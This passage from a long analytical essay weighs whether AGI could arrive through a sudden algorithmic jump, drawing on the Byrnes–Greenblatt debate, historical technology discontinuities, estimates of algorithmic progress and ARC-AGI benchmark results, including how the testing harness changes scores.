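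The table also shows how much Byrnes's picture depends on the low end of the range. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22, which would take ten H100s about three weeks. This roughly matches his guess of a couple of weeks, but it corresponds to a brain that performs only about 2 × 10^13 operations per second. If the true figure is 10^15, one training run would take a small group with ten chips three years, but a company with 100,000 chips could finish it in an afternoon. A sudden jump would still be possible, but it would probably happen at the company.

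Early versions of an algorithm also tend to waste computation. Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the GPT-4o puzzle experiment, made this point central to his reply to Byrnes. He expects the first AI of a new kind to need roughly a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. In the 10^15 row, this would take about four months on 100,000 H100s, or about three thousand years on ten. Greenblatt equates two years of recent AI progress with a roughly 400-fold gain in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. At that pace, closing a thousandfold gap would take a little over two years. Whoever had the largest clusters would therefore get AGI first, and versions that need much less computation would follow.

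Falling computing prices might also help someone find the idea sooner. One commenter put a human lifetime's computation at about 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. At the lower price, many more people could test new learning algorithms at the scale of a brain. Even so, the commenter didn't think such reasons could justify more than about a 25 percent chance of AGI within ten years unless language models contributed too. That works out to a hazard rate of 2.8 percent a year.

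All these comparisons assume an algorithm about as efficient as the brain. A program search with a poor guide can use up any amount of hardware, so the overhang matters only after somebody has found a good guide. One of the computers in the first section's example would need three million years to get through its 10^20 ten-step programs. Fifteen million of them would take 77 days, but they would need about 2,100 years for programs of 12 steps. With all of the world's AI chips, an unguided search could therefore reach programs only three or four steps longer than with one chip.

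It is also unclear whether the chips are the right type. AI chips are fast because they apply the same arithmetic to large blocks of numbers at once, whereas a symbolic search runs many small programs that branch in different directions. AlexNot, the small evolutionary system from the first section, ran on ordinary processors. A method guided by a neural network could run the network on existing AI chips, but much of the overhang might be useless for a purely symbolic method.

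### Weak versions and the lead over language models

Greenblatt's broader objection is that people usually get a poor version of a technology before a good one. An incomplete form of the new AI would appear first, and developers would combine it with language models to get some early benefit. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with a much bigger cluster would train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also argues that a simple core does not mean development will be quick. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, he says, but they still took many years of work.

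The two men disagreed most sharply over imitation. Greenblatt thought that almost any kind of AI could learn partly from human data, so early versions would reach some level within the human range of ability before the new method was fully working. Byrnes answered that imitation would be a hindrance. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means, and she would learn less if something in her brain made her repeat it. Greenblatt replied that developers only need to find some way to use the data, whether or not brains use it that way.

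The point counts against a sudden jump in program search, whoever is right about brains. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that the deep learning in Chollet's planned combination would begin by extracting reusable abstractions from massive datasets, so the system would learn from existing data from the start. Weak combinations also exist already, including Greenblatt's own GPT-4o experiment. In this case, the poor version he predicts for any new kind of AI has existed since 2024.

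The game of Go gives some evidence of how fast an AI might pass through the range of human skill. Greenblatt estimated that versions of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in computation. (A player one standard deviation above the average is better than about 84 percent of players.) At that rate, going from a skilled amateur to well beyond the world champion takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when it matches top human experts, and at that rate the same improvement takes about 40,000 times as much computation. If effective computing power grows 20-fold a year, the improvement would take about one to two years at the Go rate and three and a half years at the slower rate. A large stock of idle chips could shorten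 either period.

Byrnes drew a different comparison from Go. He likened language models to the older Go programs, which played respectably, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo, which overtook them all. Greenblatt pointed out that this is very different from a breakthrough by someone working in a basement. The comparison implies that language models will first do a substantial share of human work, and that a system trained with vast computing resources will then pass the best humans over a year or two.

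Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had this argument in September 2021, before ChatGPT was released, when Yudkowsky commented live on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky had long expected a small team to build AI that suddenly outgrew everyone's control. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected a "slow takeoff", which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, so even in a slow takeoff, world output would grow far faster than it ever has.

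Christiano had written that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI would already be changing the world before superintelligence arrived. In their exchange, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually put AI's large effects further in the future, even if those effects come earlier relative to superintelligence. Arguments about a missing algorithm have the same ambiguity, because an advance can be sudden compared with the AI just before it and still be decades away.

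They also disagreed about how much AI would matter before the jump. In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, Christiano took the fast view to imply that general AI would have an economic impact of between $10 million and $10 trillion beforehand. The low end corresponds to ten people in a basement, and the high end falls just short of his own slow view. This range spans a factor of a million, so the prediction is hard to refute. Language models have already had an economic impact far above $10 million, which rules out the low end if they count as an early form of general AI. Byrnes would say they don't count, because they belong to a different line of technology.

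Greenblatt treated the money as modest evidence for the gradual view, updating towards it by about 2 to 1. The gradual view predicted enormous investment in AI before superintelligence, while the sudden view made almost no prediction about it. An update of that size lowers the probability of the sudden view from 50 to 33 percent, or from 90 to 82 percent for someone who started out confident in it.

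His own figure was about 3 percent for the basement scenario, which he defined as a small team with fewer than 32 H100s going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He thought smaller jumps were more likely. He put the chance of an algorithmic jump worth at least two years of progress at about 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent at any time before extreme superintelligence. These estimates were low because he expected any alternative to language models to take between six months and a few years to develop, and possibly a decade, not because he was confident in language models. He put the chance that they will be the key technology at only 65 percent if AGI arrives before 2035.

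A fast-moving trend also makes a large lead harder to get. In the first section's example, a 20-point gain made a ten-year discontinuity. If the score had been rising by 10 points a year, the same gain would have made only a two-year one. The better language models become, the more a new method has to do to count as a jump, and the longer it may go without money and attention. Byrnes accepts that the new method will struggle for attention until it does things that language models can't, and he sees this as a reason to expect less warning.

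### Ten thousand lines and a store of knowledge

Chollet has taken both sides of this question. His 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* disputes the idea that an AI could improve itself faster and faster until it far surpassed humans. He argued that a brain is only one part of what makes people capable, because most of our abilities depend on language, tools and the accumulated knowledge of a civilization. He also argued that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Scientists use earlier results to do more science, and their resources have grown exponentially, yet in his judgement science advances at a roughly steady pace because new bottlenecks keep appearing.

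By January 2025, when he launched Ndea, Chollet was aiming for AI that could keep improving "with no bottlenecks in sight". He went further in a March 2026 interview, reportedly suggesting that 10,000 lines of code and a large knowledge base might be enough for AGI. By Summify's account, he also recommended looking for systems that can improve without needing human engineers at every stage. Y Combinator's own page for the interview, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, lists a chapter called "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" This confirms the subject and the number, but the title is a question, so it would be unwise to treat the figure as a firm prediction.

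The 10,000 lines are compatible with the 2017 essay. A short program that depends on a large store of knowledge resembles a person who depends on a civilization, and in both cases most of the capability comes from outside the core. The phrase about bottlenecks is harder to reconcile with the essay. Taking human engineers out of the loop would remove one bottleneck, but the essay argued that another would take its place, such as the time experiments take. Chollet may have changed his mind, or he may have meant only that he couldn't yet see the next obstacle.

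A short core algorithm is also less remarkable than it sounds. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program that can train a small language model, has about 600 lines. The time goes into training the model's parameters, which store its knowledge, and running it for millions of users. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's essay guessed that the software in a data centre that runs modern models comes to more than a gigabyte, or about 25 million lines at 40 characters each. So the length of the central algorithm does little to help a forecaster estimate the delay after its discovery.

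In a program-search system, the knowledge base could easily be the slow part. A bigger library makes programs shorter but gives the search more options at every step. With a million abstractions, a program of only 5 steps has 10^30 possible forms. The guide would have to narrow the million abstractions to the right 10 at each step to bring this down to 100,000, and it can only learn to do that from a large number of solved problems. The library and the guide therefore have to grow together, and in its early years the system would be good in a few fields and useless in others.

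Errors in the library of abstractions would spread wherever nobody can check answers exactly. Byrnes sees the same weakness in language models, and doubts that they could teach themselves indefinitely, because they would absorb their own mistakes and reason from them later. If 1 percent of new abstractions are subtly wrong and a conclusion depends on a chain of 50, about 40 percent of such conclusions will rest on at least one faulty abstraction. People would have to find and remove these faults, or the system would need a reliable way to do it.

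Byrnes sees general intelligence as the ability to work out what one doesn't know, so he would reject the idea that it is a store of knowledge somebody has to fill. He imagines a superintelligence that has never come across cryptocurrency, reads about it and experiments with the code for a day, and then understands it better than any expert. He applies the same reasoning to running a restaurant. Developers of language models might collect thousands of restaurateurs' emails or build a simulated restaurant for training, whereas a capable person starts the job and learns. If a new AI learned this way, most of the engineering on which others base their long timeline estimates would be unnecessary.

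This is persuasive for subjects that people have already written down, or where a computer can run the experiments, such as mathematics and software. Existing language models could supply much of what they contain about these subjects, so the knowledge base might fill up in weeks. But a biologist who needs to know how a tissue responds to a drug over six months has to wait six months, however good the learning algorithm is. Running many experiments in parallel helps only until the choice of the next experiment depends on the result of an earlier one.

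The delay after the idea therefore depends on how a forecast defines AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation defines it in terms of learning, so a new system could qualify while its library was still nearly empty. A forecast that defines AGI by paid work has to include extra time for the library to fill, which could take years for the parts of that work that depend on slow experiments.

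## How often technologies and algorithms have jumped

Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but cites the brain to argue that AI will be an exception. The most useful attempt to make a rough historical estimate of how rare such breakthroughs are is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which kept extending it until 2020.

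### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers began with developments that people think of as abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and found others by searching online and offering a bounty for suggestions. For each candidate, they chose a measure with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and worked out how fast it had been improving. They measured the size of a jump by how many years ahead of that trend the new record was.

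The longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year (Korzekwa, 2020). In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at the earlier rate.

Of the 38 trends in the study, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a hundred years. The researchers then set aside jumps where the earlier trend was too short or erratic to extend with confidence. That left 12 trends, or 32 percent, with a large, clear jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables and the SS Great Eastern, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it.

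Famous inventions often caused no jump. Penicillin, for example, did not produce a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because the drug it replaced also worked. The study found no ten-year jump in either of the two AI trends it included, chess ratings and image recognition.

### Flight and the atomic bomb

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in about 16 hours. They averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner, a jump that AI Impacts estimated was equal to about 350 years of progress at the previous rate.

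Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, a speed that liners averaged only around 1909. Aeroplanes then improved for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, because they couldn't cross an ocean. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, all of that improvement showed up in the record at once.

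Program search could produce a jump in the same way. Its systems might improve for years on small puzzles while language models held every record that people follow, and then become general enough to compete. But the earlier progress would give warning of such a jump, just as anyone who had plotted the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted theirs. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. The constant hazard rate in the mixture formula doesn't account for such warnings, so it may exaggerate how unpredictable AGI would be.

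Explosive power jumped for a different reason with the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that the jump was so large because materials typically store about a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy. Even the weakest nuclear source holds about a thousand times more energy than the strongest chemical one, so engineers had no intermediate source to use.

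A sudden jump in program search would require a similar gap between poor search and good search. The arithmetic doesn't suggest one, because it leaves plenty of room for half-good versions. In the first section's example, a guide that left 5 choices at each step shortened the search from three million years to ten seconds, and a mediocre guide that left 20 would still shorten it to about four months.

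The atomic bomb was also more expensive than TNT at first for the same explosive power. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. AI Impacts considers this evidence weak because the price of TNT doesn't include the other parts of a conventional bomb. Still, the 7,000-year jump in power per kilogram may not have been a jump in power per dollar. Similarly, a new algorithm could learn from far fewer examples than a language model needs but cost more for each useful piece of work.

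### How far the base rate applies

In the average trend, large and clear jumps happened at a rate of about 0.1 percent a year and accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. The second figure is more relevant to AGI because, if AI resembles the technologies in the study, it is roughly the chance that AI will pass any given level of ability during a large jump.

Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound.

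Some of the study's other choices could make jumps look rarer than they are. The researchers covered only short periods of some trends, so they may have missed jumps at other times. They also counted a jump only if it broke a clear trend, which excludes many jumps in young fields, where no long trend exists. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves out measures that start from zero, such as those of a completely new ability. It concludes that a large jump in any particular technology is unlikely, and that the arguments for treating AGI as an exception are unconvincing, though not decisively so.

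It is less clear whether the rate applies to an idea that many people are looking for. Grace leaves open whether jumps are rarer where people try harder to make progress, but the study gives some reason to think so. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. In some cases nobody had previously wanted much more of the feature. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and earlier armies may have had no use for one.

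By this reasoning, the overall usefulness of AI should rise fairly smoothly, since thousands of well-paid people are working to increase it. The ability to learn from a few examples has had less attention, so it is more likely to jump.

High-temperature superconductors are a counterexample, and perhaps the closest parallel to program search. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance when cold enough. From 1911, physicists found materials that worked at increasingly high temperatures, raising the record by about 0.4 degrees a year, but the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature. The next year a related material reached more than 90 kelvin, a gain equal to about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

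So a jump can happen even when many experts are searching a huge space of candidates. The first ceramic beat the trend by much less than its successor did, and mattered mainly because it opened up a new class of materials. Sharp changes in the rate of progress often coincide with jumps. Grace counted 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. A forecaster who sees a sudden advance in program search should therefore also expect faster progress afterwards.

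### How fast algorithms improve

Program search is itself an algorithm, so the history of algorithms may be a better guide than ships and bombs. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traces families of algorithms that each solve one type of problem. The first algorithm in a family was often a brute-force method, much like an unguided program search. During the 1970s, 34 percent of the families known by then gained an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger. That is about a 4 percent chance per year for each family. The rate fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms could not get any better or researchers had already found the easy improvements.

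Four percent is far below the break-even hazard rate of about 16 percent for the illustrative short-timeline forecast. The 4 percent figure also includes every improvement of this type, even those much smaller than program search needs.

Machine learning researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a comparison of 15 image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. The result depends on the chosen level of performance, because early models can reach an easy target with a little more computation but might need an impractical amount to reach a hard one. Better algorithms therefore seem to matter less for easy targets and to account for nearly all the progress on hard ones.

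For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the gain from better algorithms at about 3 times a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. It treats better algorithms as equivalent to a bigger model and more data, and assumes that this benefit grows by a constant percentage each year, which spreads any jump over a smooth trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this estimate with another of about 3 times a year and with a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

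Estimates from late 2025 are higher and less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra computation helps when the design stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to algorithms. They estimated that algorithms brought about a sixfold improvement a year, but estimates based on the three families ranged from 1 to 50 times a year.

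*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models released between 2023 and 2025. It estimates catch-up progress, meaning progress in reaching a level that an earlier model has already reached, at 16 to 60 times a year. The estimate includes improvements made after the main training run, which the 2024 paper mostly left out. Newer models may also have been trained more on material close to the test questions, which would inflate the figure.

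A competing method that needed a tenth of the computation that language models need would lose its advantage in about two years if language models improved 3-fold a year, and in about seven months if they improved 60-fold. But a high rate is not good evidence that researchers keep having new ideas. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

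### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one improvement at a time and measure how much more computation the model then needs. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. In small models, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, together cut it by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

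Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help more as models get bigger. The most important was the move from recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and carry a summary forward, to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted the error to the formula

L − E = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the model's prediction error, E is the part of the error that no model can remove, C is the computation used in training and A is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly the error falls as computation increases. It was 0.067 for the recurrent network and 0.093 for the transformer. Even this small difference implies that the transformer's advantage grows about sevenfold for every thousandfold increase in the recurrent network's computation.

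In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the amount of computation that notable models typically used in 2023, and estimated that even an early type of transformer would have a 352-fold advantage. Counting each doubling equally, this was 72 percent of the total gain they could account for, and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data contributed another 16 percent.

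The extrapolation is long, since a typical notable model of 2023 used tens of thousands of times as much computation as the largest experiments, and the biggest models used far more. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, compared with the central estimate of 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range.

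The yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of growing transformers of the same design improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against a recurrent network, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A steady rise in algorithmic efficiency can therefore come from applying one old idea with a growing budget.

A scale-dependent method can look bad in its first tests. Suppose a new method's advantage grows at the same rate as the transformer's, and it breaks even with the standard method at 10^21 operations. In a test where the standard method needs 10^18 operations, the new one needs seven times as many, and most researchers would drop it. In a test where the standard method needs 10^24, the new one needs a seventh as many. A laboratory with ten H100 chips could reach the break-even point in a little over a day. To show the sevenfold advantage,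 it would have to run the new method for more than five months and the standard method for about three years.

A small laboratory might therefore abandon a good method or struggle to convince investors of its value. If the method succeeds, companies with the largest clusters have the most to gain from copying it. But a laboratory can run several small tests to see whether its method improves faster with scale, even before it outperforms existing ones. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older type of data-centre chip. However, they already knew that transformers had proved better, while a laboratory with an unproven method would have to trust the extrapolation.

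Program search may avoid part of this problem. Its promised advantage is learning from very few examples, which a system can demonstrate on a small puzzle. The neural guide is the part most likely to depend on scale, because it has to learn from many solved problems before it works in unfamiliar fields.

### AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models

Three advances in deep learning show how long an idea can take to produce a visible lead and how long that lead lasts. The size of each lead is measured in years of earlier progress.

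| Advance | Earlier version of the idea | First clear lead | Size of the lead | Rivals use the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1998 | 2012 | 3 to 6 years | 2013 |
| Transformer | 2014 | 2017 | about 2.5 years | 2018 |
| Reasoning models | 2022 | 2024 | about 11 months | within months |

In the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, AlexNet got 16.4 percent wrong, while every other team got at least 25 percent wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates AlexNet's lead at 3, 4 or 6 years, depending on how one converts error rates into progress. None of these figures is reliable, because the contest had run for only two years before AlexNet entered.

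The type of network AlexNet used was much older. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates LeNet, a pioneering example, to 1998. Fourteen years later, AlexNet became the first system to combine deep neural networks with a big dataset and graphics chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Rivals could then copy the published method, and the winners of the 2013 contest also used this kind of network.

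The transformer grew out of attention, a 2014 technique that lets a network weigh up different parts of a text. Google researchers published the full design in 2017 with record results in translation, and OpenAI used it for the first GPT model a year later. The size of the jump depends heavily on how it is measured. The 2024 paper estimated that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 60. The other algorithmic gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for averaged only about 1.2-fold a year, so the transformer equalled about 20 years of progress at that rate. But developers were also increasing the computation they used about fourfold a year. With both included, the same saving equalled only about two and a half years of progress.

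Reasoning models developed from the discovery, by early 2022, that language models solve more problems if they write out their steps. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, o1 at its highest setting scored 2.28, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong conventional model from the same autumn, scored 1.97. Frontier models had been gaining about 0.35 points a year until early 2024, so the difference was worth about 11 months. (The jump in o3's ARC-AGI score was more dramatic, but it was on a single benchmark.)

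Progress on this scale also sped up, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. The best estimate of when it sped up is April 2024, several months before o1 appeared, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. In simulations with no real acceleration, the same test still detected one 38 percent of the time. Better evidence that reasoning mattered is that every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

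OpenAI didn't publish o1's training method and hid its full reasoning from users. Yet in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that anyone could download. A program-search method would probably take longer to copy, because DeepSeek already had a strong language model to build on, while rivals copying program search might have to build a new kind of system from scratch.

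All three leads were under ten years, partly because AI was already moving fast. Ho and colleagues estimate recent progress at 0.55 points a year, so a ten-year jump would now be about five times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. AlexNet is the most encouraging precedent for program search because it used neural networks, then a niche approach, to overtake the standard methods in its field, though its lead was only a few years.

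These three cases are also all successes, chosen with hindsight. The table leaves out ideas that never worked or still lack the right hardware, so the typical wait for a new idea must be longer than in these cases.

The record still gives a rough check on the hazard rate. Deep learning has had two more advances on this scale in the 14 years since AlexNet, which is about one every seven years, or 14 percent a year, for large ideas of every kind. Program search would shorten the illustrative forecast only if researchers found one particular idea at a rate of more than 16 percent a year. Help from AI might make this possible, but it would be faster than the field has recently found large ideas of any kind.

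## Benchmark records: did the missing ability arrive suddenly?

The ARC-AGI puzzles are more direct evidence about the missing ability than bridges or image recognition, because Chollet designed them to test it. If a single idea had supplied the ability, scores should have stayed low for years and then jumped. Scores have followed roughly this pattern three times, once for each version of the benchmark.

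### Seven years of scores

Most of the scores in the table come from the ARC Prize Foundation's "semi-private" set of puzzles, which the foundation doesn't publish but has to send to companies' servers when it tests their commercial models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) collects many of those scores up to February 2026. Astra's score on version 2 is OpenAI's own figure, from *GPT-6 Astra*.

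| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | 1 | Best of any kind | below 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | 1 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| By February 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% |
| May 2025 | 2 | Best models | 3% |
| Late 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | 2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
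| September 2026 | 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 95% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Version 1's scores come closest to the pattern that a missing idea would produce. If scores rose from 0 to 20 percent over the first five years, they gained 4 points a year, and at that rate the rise from 20 percent to o3's 87.5 percent would have taken about 17 more years. But small contest systems had already reached 55.5 percent in 2024, and o3's lead over them equals eight years of progress at the same rate. The leading open-source entry, at 53.5 percent, used test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on a puzzle's own examples before the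 model answers. o3 instead used a great deal of computation to reason about each puzzle. These two different methods arrived within a year of each other, and both let a system adapt while it works on a problem, which is the ability Chollet had said was missing.

o3's best result was also very expensive. Vahdati and colleagues put its cost at $4,500 a puzzle, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent for about $12. They attribute most of this 390-fold fall to running fewer attempts in parallel. As with the first atomic bombs, the jump in performance was much larger than the jump in performance per dollar.

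Version 2 went from 3 to 95 percent in 16 months, but a climb that steep doesn't require a sudden advance. A score can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, so steady improvement tends to produce an S-curve, which is slow at both ends and fast in the middle:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the number of months since May 2025, m is the month in which the score reaches 50 percent, and k sets the steepness. Fitting the curve to the 3 percent and 95 percent scores gives a k of 0.40 and an m of 8.7. The fitted score rises by about 1 point a month at the start and 10 points a month in early 2026, although the underlying improvement is steady. The curve gives 34 percent for December 2025 and 53 percent for February 2026. The actual records were 54 and 85 percent, about two and four months ahead of the curve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held the record at some point, so several companies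 were making fast progress at once, and there is no sign of a jump equal to years of progress.

Version 3 is harder to explain this way. ARC Prize (2026) announced a best score of 0.26 percent when it launched the games in March, and a revision of its paper the next month gave 0.50 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores had not improved by the start of May. Four months later Astra reached 62.7 percent under the same basic conditions. An S-curve through the March and September figures would have to be about 2.7 times as steep as the one for version 2. Even so, the rise came in three steps of no more than 33 percentage points each, from models made by two rival companies. Either an important idea spread between the companies within weeks, or each achieved its gains through ordinary development work.

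AI has also overtaken the average person faster on each new version. People averaged about 77 percent on version 1's public puzzles and 60 percent on version 2, according to the studies that Vahdati and colleagues cite. For version 3, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent. (The foundation says humans score 100 percent, meaning that people can solve every game, and it bases the scale on a strong player.) On these figures, AI passed the average person after about five years on version 1, eleven months on version 2 and just over five months on version 3. The comparisons are rough because people and models often attempted different sets of puzzles.

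Part of this acceleration comes from how the foundation builds its tests. Version 1 appeared before language models were much use on such problems. For the later versions, the designers looked for problems that people could solve and current models couldn't. Scores on such a test start near zero almost by definition, and the next generation of models can then score much higher without learning to do anything fundamentally new.

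### How version 3's scoring bends the curve

Version 3 scores a solved level by dividing a strong tester's number of actions by the player's and squaring the result. A system that takes 5 times as many actions as the tester scores 4 percent, one that takes 2.5 times as many scores 16 percent, and one that takes 1.25 times as many scores 64 percent. Halving the actions from 5 times the tester's to 2.5 times therefore adds 12 points, while halving them again adds 48.

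If each model had solved every level and been equally inefficient on all of them, Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.50 percent would mean it took about 14 times as many actions as the tester. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8 percent, would have taken 3.6 times as many, Claude Opus 5 1.8 times and Astra 1.3 times. From Sol to Astra, the score rose eightfold, but the number of actions would have fallen by a factor of less than three.

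The early models failed most levels, and an unsolved level scores zero. A score of 0.5 percent could also come from a system that plays 1 level in 200 perfectly and can't finish the rest. This creates a threshold, since a model that nearly solves a level gets no more credit than one that presses buttons at random.

The threshold is sharper because a game's levels must be solved in order. They also get harder, and a player who is stuck on the second never reaches the sixth. Suppose a game has six levels and a model has the same chance of solving each one it reaches. With a 50 percent chance, it will complete about 16 percent of the levels on average. An 80 percent chance gives 49 percent, and a 95 percent chance gives 84 percent. Going from 80 to 95 percent therefore raises the average by slightly more than going from 50 to 80 percent.

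Taking the square roots of the overall scores roughly undoes the squaring. An S-curve fitted to these square roots is still almost twice as steep as version 2's. The threshold and the sequence of levels probably explain some of the remaining difference, but nobody can say how much without results for each level.

### Two harnesses and two very different scores

To play a game, a model needs software called a harness, which passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize used a plain harness for every company's models so that differences in score would reflect the models and their weaknesses would be easy to see.

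In July 2026 OpenAI argued that its models were more capable than their results with the plain harness suggested. The harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it with a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again at every move, and eventually could no longer see its early moves.

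OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning, and instead of deleting old material, it used compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of what has happened so far. On the public games, Sol scored 38.3 percent, up from 13.3, and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI's commercial products use the same two settings, and neither gives the model any information about the games.

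When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize reported its scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own tools for managing memory, including saved reasoning and compaction. Astra scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000 with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent for about $19,000 with the adapter.

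Reasoning effort mattered much more in the Standard harness, where raising it from medium to maximum increased Astra's score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 98 percent at every setting from medium upwards. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. Astra should have little private reasoning to save at that setting, so much of the adapter's benefit may have come from a better record of the game.

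Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which is misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW, which had made the comparison itself, pointed out that Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness. The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in a few months is still very large.

The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The adapter seems more relevant to whether a language model can learn an unfamiliar game efficiently, since a person playing the game doesn't forget their reasoning after each move. If memory settings make this much difference, some of the ability may have existed before it appeared in the official scores.

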